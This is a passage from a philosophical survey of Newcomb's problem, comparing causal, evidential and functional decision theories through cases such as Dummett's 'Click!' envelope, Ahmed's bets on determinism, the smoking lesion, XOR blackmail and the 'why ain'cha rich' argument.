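Price and Liu think Horgan could have made a stronger move by disputing the causal facts. They adapt a case from the philosopher Michael Dummett, in which a man discovers that if he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it never contains a bill. He can find no ordinary explanation. Price and Liu add that saying the word costs him tuppence. Saying nothing then dominates, because the envelope already either contains a bill or doesn't. Dummett thought it would still be rational to say "Click!" In 1954 he called the link between the word and the missing bill "quasi-causal", but by 1964 he was willing to call it backward causation.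 If it is backward causation, paying the tuppence is also rational under CDT.

To decide which description is correct, a causal theorist needs a criterion for causation, and Price and Liu argue that both kinds of criterion raise a problem. She could choose one that does not mention rational action, such as the rule that causes never come later than their effects. She must then explain why a sensible person should respect it when ignoring it keeps the bills away. Or she could say that A causes B when doing A is a rational way to get B. But then she has to know whether saying "Click!" is rational before she can say what it causes, and CDT cannot help her find out. Price and Liu conclude that she would presumably have to borrow the evidential theorist's account of rationality.

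Appealing to what would have happened doesn't help, because that is in dispute too. In another of Dummett's examples, Smith opens two boxes, finds £10 in each, and says that opening one would have got him only £10. Jones can reply that if Smith had opened only one, the psychologist would have put £1,000 in each.

Price and Liu support their case with an analogy to chance. Lewis held that nothing should be called "chance" unless knowing about it could properly guide our degrees of belief. He also accepted that if a reliable crystal ball shows how a fair coin will land, we should go by the ball and not by the coin's fairness. It would be absurd to see in the ball that the coin will land tails and still accept an even bet on heads because the coin is fair. Price and Liu think two-boxers make the same kind of mistake when they stick to causation.

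This analogy is weaker than it looks. Causal theorists also use evidence about things they cannot influence, and one who saw a full box in a crystal ball would become confident that it was full. But they refuse to choose an act because of the evidence that the act itself would provide, and the coin example has no counterpart to this. Causal theorists also may not need to borrow an evidential account of rationality, since one might start from the judgement that two-boxing is rational and base her view of causation on it. The demand for an explanation is harder to avoid. If causation is independent of rational choice, there should be some reason why choosers must hold fixed what they do not cause.

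Kment offers a motive for the same-past rule that even an opponent of CDT can appreciate. Someone who is deciding what to do should accept the facts that her decision does not affect, and ask what is best given those facts. Dwelling on worlds where those facts are different is wishful thinking. But Kment also argues that standard CDT itself violates this principle in worlds with deterministic laws.

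### Bets on the past and on the laws

If the laws are deterministic, the state of the universe yesterday determines whether a woman raises her arm today. If she leaves it down, any scenario in which she raises it must differ from the actual world in its past or its laws, and her act causes neither difference. Taken literally, same-past comparability therefore forbids comparing the two options. Causal theorists have to relax it, and Lewis does so by allowing a small miracle. Others, including Cian Dorr, keep the laws and let the past differ, perhaps only slightly, all the way back. *Why would you do that?*, a blog post by a defender of CDT, warns that every answer has problems.

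The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised bets that bring out the trouble, and Kment works through them. In the first, let N be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws, guarantees that the woman will not raise her arm. She is certain that determinism is true, and each option commits her to a bet on N:

| | N true | N false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
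| Keep arm down | $1 | −$10 |

In Lewis's construction, yesterday is the same whatever she does, and so is the truth of N. If its probability is p, CDT gives:

U(raise) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(keep down) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

CDT values raising the arm $9 above keeping it down, whatever p is. But if she raises it, N is false and she loses $1, and if she keeps it down, N is true and she wins $1. EDT therefore recommends keeping it down, and Ahmed and Kment both think this is right. CDT's comparison depends on two cells of the table, the $10 prize and the $10 loss, that she is certain she cannot reach. Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem is easier to defend, because a fallible predictor sometimes leaves a million for someone who takes both boxes.

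A causal theorist can escape this bet by holding the laws fixed and letting the past vary. Yesterday is then different in the scenario where the arm goes up, so N is false there and CDT agrees with EDT. But Kment constructs another bet for her with the same payoffs, on whether yesterday's actual state would rule out raising the arm under whatever laws hold in the scenario. Because she holds the laws fixed, this proposition has the same truth value in both scenarios, and raising the arm again comes out $9 ahead. Someone can therefore design such a bet whether she holds the past or the laws fixed.

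Ahmed's other bet is on the laws. The agent must assert or deny a principle L that, if true, is a deterministic law. She gets one point for saying something true and none for saying something false. Suppose she is 95% confident of L and thinks she is equally likely to assert or deny it whether or not it is true. It seems obvious that she should assert it.

With Lewis's small miracles, CDT gives a different answer. Suppose L is true. If she asserts it, she scores a point, but she would also have scored a point by denying it, because a miracle would have made L false. If she denies it, she scores nothing, and she would also have scored nothing by asserting it, because a miracle would again have made L false. The options therefore tie whenever L is true. If L is false, and would be false whatever she said, only the denial scores. The expected scores are 0.475 for asserting L and 0.525 for denying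 it, so according to CDT she should deny something she is almost sure is true.

*Why would you do that?* adds a problem about motives that doesn't depend on determinism. Suppose you are afraid of heights and stay away from a cliff edge. To evaluate walking to the edge, you could imagine yourself without the fear. That scenario might look attractive, but you can't get rid of your fear by choosing to walk. If you instead keep your actual motives, the nearest scenario is one where a glitch in your brain sends you towards the edge. You would then probably turn round at once and seek medical advice, but that isn't what you want to know about when you consider going. Your motives are part of the past, so the same-past rule preserves them, and applying it strictly gives the wrong scenario.

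### Replies on behalf of causal decision theory

James Joyce, a leading causal theorist, accepts CDT's verdict in a version of the arm bet where the agent is highly confident of a deterministic law but not certain of it. If the law holds, he argues, only one act is open to her, so she has no real choice. She should consider only the case where the law fails and both acts are possible. In that case the same past can lead to either act, so the comparison is fair and raising the arm wins.

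Kment thinks a determined decision may still be a real one, since the past might determine an act by determining that the agent genuinely decides on it. He also tests Joyce's reasoning with a bet on determinism. Betting on determinism pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 if it is false. An agent who ignores the case in which she has no real choice will bet against determinism to gain a dollar, even if she is nearly certain that determinism is true. Joyce preserves the same-past rule by telling the agent to disregard the possibility she considers most likely, much as Stern suggested that the Newcomb player decide as if she were intervening.

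Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson change CDT instead. They argue that an outcome is irrelevant to an option if the agent is certain that the two could occur together only by breaking the actual laws. In the arm bet, this eliminates the $10 prize for raising the arm and the $10 loss for keeping it down. That leaves a $1 loss for raising it and a $1 gain for keeping it down, so the revised theory gives the answer Ahmed wanted.

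Kment shows that the filter lets too much through when a coin is involved. Suppose someone tossed a coin yesterday that had a 40% chance of heads. Raising the arm wins $1 if N is true or the coin landed heads, and keeping it down wins $1 if N is true and the coin landed tails. Each option can lawfully win or lose, so the filter removes nothing, and the revised theory gives these values:

U(raise) = 0.6p + 0.4

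U(keep down) = 0.6p

But raising the arm guarantees that N is false, so it wins only if the coin lands heads, which has a 40% chance. Keeping it down guarantees that N is true and wins if the coin lands tails, which has a 60% chance. The filter applies to whole outcomes, so it cannot separate the possible way of winning from the impossible one.

The bet on L needs a further repair, and Sandgren and Williamson suggest two. One is to deny that the bet involves a genuine decision. The other borrows an idea from Daniel Nolan and lets the nearest scenario be impossible, combining the actual past and laws with a different act. This would satisfy the same-past rule, but a causal theorist who accepts it can no longer criticise FDT for asking agents to imagine the impossible. Without the separate filter, it also leaves CDT with the wrong answer to the first arm bet.

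### What the agent can still hold fixed

Kment replaces CDT with a theory built on the principle about wishful thinking. Under this principle, if the agent is certain of a fact that her decision does not affect, that fact must hold in every scenario she considers. In the arm bet, one such fact is that, given the laws, she raises her arm only if N is false. CDT goes wrong because Lewis's construction violates the principle by including a scenario where she raises her arm and N is true.

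In Kment's theory, the agent evaluates each option on the assumption that the unaffected facts permit it. If she is certain that those facts do not determine her act, the assumption adds no information and she gets CDT's answer. If she is certain that they do, then assuming that they permit an act amounts to assuming that she performs it, and she gets EDT's answer. If she is unsure, the value of an option is a weighted average of its CDT and EDT values.

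Kment sometimes disagrees with Ahmed about the laws. Suppose there is a 60% chance that L is true and the past determines that the agent will deny it, a 10% chance that L is true and she will assert it, and a 30% chance that L is false and either act is possible. Asserting L is compatible only with the second and third possibilities, and given those, L has a one-in-four chance of being true. Denying L is compatible only with the first and third, and given those, L has a one-in-three chance of being false. Kment concludes that she should deny L, although she is 70% confident that it is true.

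In Newcomb's problem, the theory makes the right choice depend on what the player believes about determinism. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable and the player initially thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty. If she is certain that her choice is undetermined, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If she is certain that it is determined, the figures are $990,000 and $11,000. Even if the past gives one of the options a chance of 0.9999, she should still take both boxes, and the figures change only when the past fully determines her choice. Kment recognises that so sudden a jump seems implausible, but he answers that her confidence that the box is full, assuming that one-boxing is possible, jumps at the same point.

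That answer explains the jump but doesn't make it much easier to accept. Few players would be near the jump, however. If a player is unsure about determinism and thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, Kment's weighted average favours one-boxing once she gives determinism a probability of about 0.2%. Hardly anyone is more than 99.8% certain that their will is undetermined. A theory that takes seriously the idea that the past is fixed therefore tells most people to take one box.

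Kment allows the player to rely on the dominance argument only if two conditions hold. The contents of the box must not depend on her act, and her confidence that the box is full must stay the same if she assumes that either option is possible. The second condition fails for anyone who thinks that her choice may be determined and that the predictor probably foresaw it.

The principle about wishful thinking doesn't rule out EDT. When an evidential theorist supposes that she takes one box, she keeps everything she was already certain of, because conditioning never raises a probability of zero. She changes only the probabilities of the remaining possibilities, including the possibility that the box is full. To reach two-boxing in the undetermined case, Kment also needs the player to defer to a better-informed self who knows all the facts her choice doesn't affect, including what is in the box.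 A one-boxer can accept the ban on wishful thinking but refuse to defer, because the better-informed self no longer has to treat her own choice as evidence about the box.

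## Can one test separate Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion?

A one-boxer who refuses to defer to a better-informed self still has to say what she would do in the smoking lesion problem, where smoking is harmless but indicates a lesion that causes cancer. Neal knows of nobody who denies that she should smoke. The usual explanation is that the argument for abstaining relies on a comparison as unfair as the one in the mismatched aspirin trial.

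In the third question of *What makes counterfactuals comparable?*, Leong uses this explanation to challenge the one-boxer. She needs the explanation to be right to keep the standard reason for smoking, but if it is right, her own comparison of a full box with an empty one seems unfair too. The difficulty is greatest for someone who wants to smoke and also take one box, as functional decision theorists do. Kovařík answered Leong's first two questions but did not understand the third, so the model-relative definition of comparability came without an answer to it.

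### One table for two problems

We can give both problems the same numbers, so that one table describes both populations. Suppose that half of all people carry the lesion, that 90% of carriers smoke and that 90% of non-carriers abstain. Carriers always die of cancer, and nobody else does. Smoking is worth $1,000 and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. In Newcomb's problem, suppose that half the players take one box and that the predictor correctly predicts the choices of 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers.

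| | No lesion / full box | Lesion / empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain / take one box | 45% of people, $1,000,000 | 5% of people, $0 |
| Smoke / take both boxes | 5% of people, $1,001,000 | 45% of people, $1,000 |

An abstainer has a 90% chance of being free of the lesion, and a smoker has a 10% chance. EDT therefore values abstaining at $900,000 and smoking at $101,000, the same figures as for one-boxing and two-boxing. CDT uses the overall rate of 50% for both acts and gets $500,000 for abstaining and $501,000 for smoking.

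A test based only on payoffs and frequencies cannot separate the two problems. A test based on timing cannot either, because the lesion and the contents of the box are both in place before the agent chooses. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Gibbard and Harper with the insight that relabelling turns one problem into the other. Replacing "predisposition" with "lesion" and "prediction" with "cancer" changes neither the evidential nor the causal theorist's calculation. If the problems call for different choices, the reason must be how the correlation arises.

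### A promise made early enough

CDT recommends smoking and taking both boxes. Causal theorists see this consistency as a strength and use it to argue by analogy. They say that abstaining is clearly irrational and that one-boxing must be too, because leaving $1,000 behind can't fill the box, just as abstaining can't remove the lesion.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a thought experiment in which even a causal theorist treats the two cases differently. She can make either of two promises: to take only one box, binding her before the predictor studies her, or not to smoke, binding her before any cancer spreads. She will make the first because, if the predictor responds to it with its usual 90% accuracy, her expected winnings rise from $101,000 to $900,000. She will refuse to make the second because it would deprive her of $1,000 worth of pleasure without affecting the lesion.

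This is because the two cases have different causal structures. In Newcomb's problem, the player's disposition to choose one way or the other causes both her act and the forecast. In the smoking case, the lesion causes the disposition to smoke and separately causes the cancer. Changing the disposition early enough would therefore change the forecast in Newcomb's problem, but not the cancer in the smoking case. Both camps can accept this description without first settling which decision theory is right.

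But this difference is not yet a reason to take one box, because the predictor has finished studying the player by the time she faces the boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to behave as if one had already committed to it. Some causal theorists, including Joyce, reject that step. They accept that a rational agent may want to bind herself in advance to an act that would be irrational if she were not bound. The two promises therefore show where the problems differ, but a player who made no promise can still ask why the difference should matter to her.

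### The tickle defence

An evidential theorist can try to separate the cases without relying on causation. According to the tickle defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s, the lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them a craving. The agent can notice this craving, or "tickle", before she decides, and it is already evidence that she has the lesion. Whether she then smokes gives her no further evidence about it.

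Suppose that 95% of carriers and 5% of non-carriers feel the craving, and that among people who feel it, carriers and non-carriers smoke equally often. The same holds among people who don't feel it. The figures in the table stay as they were if about 94% of people with the craving smoke and about 6% of the others do. Someone with the craving then has a 95% chance of carrying the lesion, whatever she does:

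V(abstain) = 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $50,000

V(smoke) = 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000

The craving screens off the lesion from the act, so EDT recommends smoking. An agent who knows how she feels should compare smokers and abstainers who feel the same way, much as a patient with a mild headache should look at other people with mild headaches.

Whether this also works in Newcomb's problem depends on what the predictor detects. If it detects an inclination that the player can notice too, she can infer from that inclination what the box probably contains, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. In an essay that Gallow reviews, José Luis Bermúdez thinks that realistic cases are like this. On his view, a player can collect all the readily available information about the forecast before she acts, so her act gives her no further evidence about it and the two theories agree. Bermúdez reserves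 the name "Newcomb's problem" for cases where they disagree, so he denies that these are Newcomb problems.

A one-boxer can answer that the predictor tracks her final choice, including any last-moment thoughts, and that no earlier feeling does. EDT would then recommend smoking in the smoking lesion and one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, as she wanted.

But this answer compares a lesion that acts on desires with a predictor that tracks decisions. Neal removes the mismatch by describing a lesion that acts on the rule by which people decide. In his story, everyone wants to smoke, and everyone once believed, wrongly, that smoking was correlated with cancer without causing it. Some people smoked anyway and others abstained. Researchers later found a real correlation of this kind. When they assigned people at random to smoke or not, cancer rates did not differ. Interviews also found no difference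 in desires or beliefs between smokers and abstainers. The only explanation left is that the lesion inclines people towards a rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking. Since nobody feels a tickle, EDT recommends abstaining.

Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, dismissed such a lesion as absurd. He argued that if it promotes smoking at all, it should also do so among people who have never heard of the correlation, and for them EDT and CDT give the same advice. Neal replies that in his story everybody has heard of it. Eells objected instead that rational people all use the correct rule whether or not they have a lesion. Neal points out that careful people have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for decades, so many of them must be mistaken despite their good intentions.

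Neal would still smoke. He imagines noticing that people who decide rationally get cancer more often than people who don't, perhaps because one gene affects both their thinking and their health. It would be strange to try to avoid cancer by deciding irrationally. An evidential theorist can say that this begs the question, since she doesn't think that abstaining is irrational. She can consistently abstain and take one box, but she is then separating causes that she can detect in herself from causes that she can't, rather than lesions from predictors.

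Neal then offers her a test for the lesion at a small fee. She would smoke whatever the result, because smoking would no longer be evidence about whether she has the lesion. If paying for the test is as good a sign as abstaining that she is free of the lesion, then paying and smoking is worth $901,000 minus the fee. Abstaining without the test is worth $900,000, so she should pay anything up to $1,000. Neal finds it irrational to pay for the test when she will smoke whatever it shows. Ahmed has replied to a similar argument about a gene and Newcomb's boxes. He argues that she faces different problems before and after the test, because her acts are symptoms of what she wants to know only before it, and that treating this difference as irrelevant presupposes that EDT is wrong. His reply keeps EDT consistent, but few people who share Neal's intuition will find it satisfying.

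Some evidential theorists have strengthened the defence into a "metatickle" defence, in which the agent also treats the course of her own deliberation as evidence. Richard Jeffrey proposed a related requirement, ratification, under which an agent should choose only an act that still looks best on the assumption that she has already decided on it. According to *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023), Lewis and Skyrms argued that such attempts to reconcile evidential and causal decision theory fail, but Huttegger has since developed a theory of deliberation that does reconcile them. His success would not help a one-boxer, because, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, the versions of EDT that use ratification or metatickles recommend taking both boxes as well as smoking.

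### A letter about termites

Yudkowsky and Soares rely little on the smoking lesion. In their formal version, the agent has to be uncertain about her own desires, and in a population of evidential theorists nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation. They suggest that philosophers abandon the problem. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a journal, makes a similar point in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Ahmed and Price have convinced him that such medical cases would have to be highly unusual, and he does not accept them as a refutation of EDT.

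A better test is XOR blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein published in 2015. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who never errs and never lies finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true ("XOR" in logic): she has termites, or she will pay. The letter explains this arrangement.

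| | She would pay | She would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No termites | The letter comes and she loses $1,000 | No letter comes and she loses nothing |
| Termites | No letter comes and she loses $1,000,000 | The letter comes and she loses $1,000,000 |

Once the letter has arrived, paying would prove that the house is sound, and refusing would prove that it has termites. EDT therefore compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and recommends paying. But paying doesn't get rid of any termites. If 1% of houses have them, people who would pay lose $10,990 on average and people who would refuse lose $10,000. The extra $990 only ensures that payers get the letter when their house is sound rather than when it has termites.

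Self-knowledge does not help the homeowner. Even if she knows she is about to pay, her act is still perfectly correlated with the state of her house, given the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that neither the tickle defence nor ratification can stop her from paying. Only certainty that she would never pay could stop her, because EDT would then have no paying scenario to evaluate.

This conclusion depends on the predictor's method. Suppose the predictor relied on an inclination that she could feel and occasionally act against. She could then infer from the letter and the inclination whether she had termites. Paying would give her no further evidence, so EDT would recommend keeping the money. XOR blackmail therefore defeats the tickle defence only if nothing she can notice in herself is as informative as the act. One-boxers who rely on EDT have to make the same assumption about Newcomb's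 problem, so they cannot easily object to it here.

EDT can go wrong even without a predictor. In another case from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent may take $1 or $100. She believes that she almost always takes the $1, and that she would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray had struck her brain, in which case she would need a $1,000 check-up. EDT recommends the $1 because it compares a gain of $1 with a net loss of $900, but this compares a healthy version of her with an injured one. Yudkowsky and Soares think EDT goes wrong because it preserves too many correlations between the act and the world, while CDT preserves too few.

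The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, takes the same view of the two theories. Its *New paper* (2017) lists several problems in which EDT succeeds and CDT fails, and adds XOR blackmail as one in which EDT fails. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis that EDT recommends "managing the news", or choosing an act for what it would reveal. But they deny that Newcomb's problem shows this, because FDT and other rivals of EDT also recommend one-boxing. This weakens the argument by analogy for two-boxing. EDT may be wrong to compare infested houses with sound ones but still right to recommend one-boxing, provided that someone can find a better reason to one-box.

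### Dependence on a decision procedure

FDT supplies such a reason by replacing causal dependence with a broader relation. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, call it subjunctive dependence, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. It holds between the outputs of two calculators working out the same sum, even if neither affects the other. It also includes ordinary causation, as when a scribe copies down a calculator's answer. But it doesn't hold between the colors of two calculators that both happen to be pink, because if one had been green, the other would still have been pink.

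FDT treats the forecast as matching the player's choice in the way two calculators' answers match, and the lesion as matching it only in the way the calculators' colours match. An FDT agent therefore doesn't imagine the cancer changing with her choice. When she receives a termite letter, she imagines that a different response would have changed whether the letter came, but not whether the house was infested, so she refuses to pay.

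CDT also recommends refusing, but it differs from FDT on what would have happened if the homeowner had paid. Suppose she has termites, gets the letter and refuses. If she follows CDT, she will say that if she had paid, the letter would still have come and the infallible predictor would have been wrong, whereas if she follows FDT, she will say that no letter would have come.

Yudkowsky and Soares need an extra step for the smoking lesion, because the lesion changes what the agent wants. She is running one of two procedures, one with the craving and one without, and can't tell which. The output of the craving procedure controls her behaviour only if she has the lesion. They calculate that smoking is better by $1,000 times the probability of the lesion, which is $500 if half the population has it.

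This theory gives the one-boxer a rule about fair comparison. Two scenarios may differ only in what depends on the output of her decision procedure. The rule excludes EDT's comparison in the smoking and termite cases and CDT's comparison in Newcomb's problem, so it does constrain decision theories. But it is harder to say why anyone who does not already accept FDT should accept the rule. It has the same form as the same-past rule, with another relation replacing causation. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that each method of constructing scenarios has its own notion of dominance, including an evidential one on which abstaining "dominates" smoking. They therefore refuse to treat dominance as a neutral standard, and a rule of comparability taken from FDT is no more neutral.

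In the post *Counterfactuals*, Leong compares the two problems directly and tries to explain the difference more simply. The post assumes a perfect predictor and a lesion that fully determines both smoking and cancer. The lesion lies outside the part of the brain that makes decisions and influences that part by releasing hormones. We can imagine the hormones never arriving, which departs from the story but is physically possible. It is much harder to imagine a brain deciding on one act while the body performs another, unless we add something new, such as a chip that overrides the brain.

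Leong thinks that convention also matters. A predictor's purpose is to predict, so if it fails, we feel that we are no longer discussing the same problem. But the lesion can lose its influence on smoking and still cause cancer. This plausibly explains why readers react differently to the two stories, but an agent deciding what to do has little reason to care which changes readers would tolerate. The explanation also depends on the lesion's position. Neal's lesion shapes the rule by which a person decides, and it is not obvious that there would be any hormones to intercept.

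Gallow mentions Calvinists, for whom resisting temptation is evidence that God chose them for heaven long ago. If God's choice makes people resist, it works like the lesion. If God had instead chosen the people He foresaw resisting, His choice would work like the prediction in Newcomb's problem. The correlation between resisting and being chosen could be the same in both cases, even though the causal story differs.

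### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz doubts that FDT's central relation is well defined, because the agent has to reason from a mathematical impossibility. In a proof by contradiction, everything follows from such a supposition. If FDT recommends one box, then supposing that it recommends two would imply that the opaque box is empty, that it contains a million dollars and that it contains a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this by giving the agent a graph that already specifies what depends on what. They admit that nobody yet knows how to derive such a graph from observation and experiment, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

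Schwarz also asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT gives a different answer in this problem may assume that its answers to other problems stay the same. If not, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different situation. He sees no reason why she should not instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box. That supposition is possible, and it seems to separate the two problems, because a predictor who studies her responds to the kind of agent she is, and the lesion does not. It returns to the idea behind the early promise and leaves the same gap between having a disposition and choosing now.

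One of Schwarz's cases suggests that FDT draws the line in an odd place. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. Nobody predicts the man's choice, and his father's decision counts as dependent on his procedure only because both men used the same one. To most people, the man's existence will look much more like the lesion than like a prediction, since he exists whatever he decides. If they are right, FDT's test allows some comparisons that it ought to forbid.

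Schwarz raises a related difficulty about fairness. Yudkowsky and Soares regard a problem as fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem, and by this standard Newcomb's problem is fair. Schwarz asks what "depends" means here. FDT comes out ahead only if the word is read in a way chosen to suit it. An evidential theorist will read it as evidential dependence, and EDT will then often do better than FDT. A causal theorist will say that the player's winnings also depend on the contents of the box, which she doesn't control.

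Schwarz accepts that his own judgements are no more neutral. He thinks it would be insane not to pay a blackmailer $1 to avoid ruin, even if people disposed to refuse rarely receive threats. FDT recommends refusing, and he concedes that neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts.

### Predictors that sort and predictors that simulate

Neal asks instead how the predictor manages to be right. A predictor that sorts people into categories works much as the lesion does, because something in the player's background influences both her choice and the forecast. She may not know which of her traits matter, but Neal argues that she should take both boxes anyway, because she would take both if she knew all the causal links, whatever they were.

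A one-boxer who refuses to defer to a better-informed self will also refuse here. But the early promise supports Neal's classification. If the predictor looked only at a player's height and schooling, she would gain nothing by binding herself to one-boxing before the examination, because the forecast, like the lesion, does not respond to her disposition.

Neal connects the two problems through an impersonal version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. It samples a population and fills every opaque box if most people take one box, and none if most take both. A player knows that 80% of the population make the same choice, but not which one. If she thinks both possibilities equally likely beforehand and considers herself typical, her choice has an 80% chance of matching the majority. Under EDT, one-boxing is then worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000.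 But within each population, all the opaque boxes have the same contents, so every two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than every one-boxer.

FDT's recommendation in this version is unclear. The predictor never examined the player, but some people in its sample may have reasoned exactly as she does. To find out how the forecast depends on her decision procedure, she would need a kind of graph that nobody yet knows how to construct.

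Many people take one box even when they think the predictor works from general patterns. Neal describes a 1992 experiment in which Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 participants that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers and had been right about most previous participants. About 65% took one box. The program did not exist and the stakes were around a dollar, so the result is weak evidence about considered judgement. Neal borrows Shafir and Tversky's explanation, "quasi-magical thinking", in which uncertainty leads people to make a choice they would not make if they knew the real situation, whatever it turned out to be.

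Neal's exception is a predictor who is right, say, 99.99% of the time. A stray memory or a broken pencil could change someone's choice, which is why he thinks that only a simulation of the player's thoughts could be so accurate. He assumes that the simulation would be conscious, so while she deliberates, the player should think it equally likely that she is the original and that she is the copy. The effect of taking one box instead of two depends on which she is:

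| The chooser is | Effect of one-boxing on the real player's winnings |
|---|---|
| The real player | −$1,000 |
| The simulation | +$1,000,000 |

U(one box) − U(both boxes) = 0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

CDT therefore recommends taking one box, because if she is the simulation, her choice to do so causes the predictor to fill it. The odds need not be even, as any probability above 1 in 1,001 that she is the simulation is enough. No one simulates the smoker, so CDT still recommends smoking. Neal thus uses causation alone, without backtracking or impossible suppositions, to recommend both one-boxing and smoking, the combination that Leong's question made difficult.

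The argument works only if the simulated chooser cares about the real player's money. If she does not, Neal grants that she should decide as if she were the original, and CDT then recommends taking both boxes. He thinks such indifference would be bizarre between two people with almost the same thoughts. The simulation must also be conscious, since otherwise the player would know that she was the original, and Neal would treat the forecast like one based on categories. In FDT, the simulation need only compute what the player computes, whether or not it is conscious. Neal and functional decision theorists therefore both recommend one-boxing when the prediction comes from a conscious copy, but they disagree when it comes from an equally accurate model that has no experiences.

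They may also disagree about the 90% predictor in the original story. Neal expects that any predictor that accurate, if people could build it today, would base its forecasts on categories. If so, its forecasts should be grouped with the smoking lesion.

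## Is it fair to compare what one-boxers and two-boxers earn?

An onlooker who knows nothing about how the predictor works can still see that, over many games, one-boxers end up far richer than two-boxers. But this compares different people instead of one player's options, and one group may have had better chances. Equal-opportunity comparability therefore requires that both groups face each possible situation equally often.

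### Riches reserved for the irrational

One-boxers point to their higher earnings and taunt two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", which philosophers now use as the name of the argument. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells presents it through two players who face the predictor once a month. Eva follows EDT and takes one box, while Casey follows CDT and takes both. Each forgets every game before the next, so she always believes she is playing only once. With a 90% reliable predictor, Eva averages $900,000 a month and Casey averages $101,000.

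One version of the argument adds that rational people choose whatever has the highest expected return. Wells objects that "expected return" just means the value EDT assigns to an option, so the premise assumes EDT. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation: people like Eva end up richer than people like Casey, and the best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice and CDT does not. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) quotes a version by Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, who stress that everyone can foresee the gap in wealth. Casey therefore knowingly chooses the option that does worse on average.

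Gibbard and Harper gave the standard reply, the opportunity defence, and Lewis and Joyce endorsed it. Lewis writes in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million", since their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose. Schwarz adds in *Why ain'cha rich?* that the two-boxer, unlike the one-boxer, made the most of the boxes she was offered. On this view, the predictor put the million only in the boxes of people it expected to choose irrationally.

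Yudkowsky and Soares accept that someone can always invent a problem that rewards a bad theory, and they invented one themselves that rewards choosing alphabetically. But they point out that Newcomb's predictor responds only to the decision it expects, not to how the player reaches it, so in their view the problem punishes two-boxers rather than rational agents. This answers the charge that the predictor favours a way of thinking, but not the opportunity defence, which relies only on the fact that the money was already there for most one-boxers and missing for most two-boxers.

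Lewis reluctantly called the dispute a standoff. He would have liked a mirror image of Newcomb's problem, in which one-boxers had to admit that a predictor enriches people who are irrational by EDT's own standard. Suppose the predictor announces that it will leave a million exactly when it expects the player to make the choice that EDT calls irrational. If M is the presence of the million, EDT favours one box when:

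P(M given one box) > P(M given both boxes) + 0.001

The 0.001 is $1,000 as a fraction of $1 million. If the inequality holds, EDT counts two-boxing as irrational, so the predictor rewards two-boxers and the inequality is false. If the left side is smaller than the right, EDT counts one-boxing as irrational, so the predictor rewards one-boxers and the left side is larger. If the sides are equal, neither choice is irrational and the predictor never leaves a million, so both probabilities are about zero and the sides are not equal. All three cases lead to a contradiction, so Lewis's mirror image is impossible. Once an evidential theorist expects a choice to come with a million dollars, she must call that choice rational, so she can never be in Casey's position.

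### Money for people with blue eyes

Wells describes a game called Bluecomb to show what goes wrong in the argument from riches. The boxes are the usual ones, but yesterday an observer filled the opaque box if it judged that the player had blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and usually gets a million dollars. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and usually gets $1,000. Blue leaves $1,000 behind each time, while Green could not have done better. If most one-boxers in this game had blue eyes, a theory that recommended one-boxing would have rich followers and still be a bad theory.

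Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor works by scanning brains for a neural property, E, which one-boxers usually have and two-boxers usually lack. Eva's riches would then come from having E, just as Blue's come from having blue eyes.

An evidential theorist can reply that Blue knows what colour her eyes are, as Wells mentions in a footnote. Taking one box therefore gives her no further evidence about what the observer saw, so EDT recommends taking both, by the same reasoning as in the tickle defence. Only an imaginary third theory, which Wells calls the insane theory, recommends taking one. Eva, by contrast, does not know whether she has E, and her choice is evidence that she does. Bluecomb proves that riches can be a bad guide to rationality, which an evidential theorist can accept. But to extend this lesson to Newcomb's problem, Wells has to treat a property that the player can't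 detect like one that she already knows she has.

A functional decision theorist has a different answer, based on the early promise that separated Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion. A promise to take one box, made before the observer arrives, would not change anyone's eye color, but it might change the result of a brain scan. If E is fixed from birth and no promise could affect it, the scan is much more like the observer in Bluecomb.

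### Four cases about Jones and Black

*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* (Ahmed 2019) attacks the opportunity defence more directly, arguing that a poor two-boxer may have had an opportunity to make a million after all. It starts from a kind of story that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt invented in 1969 to argue that people can be morally responsible for something even if they could not have done otherwise.

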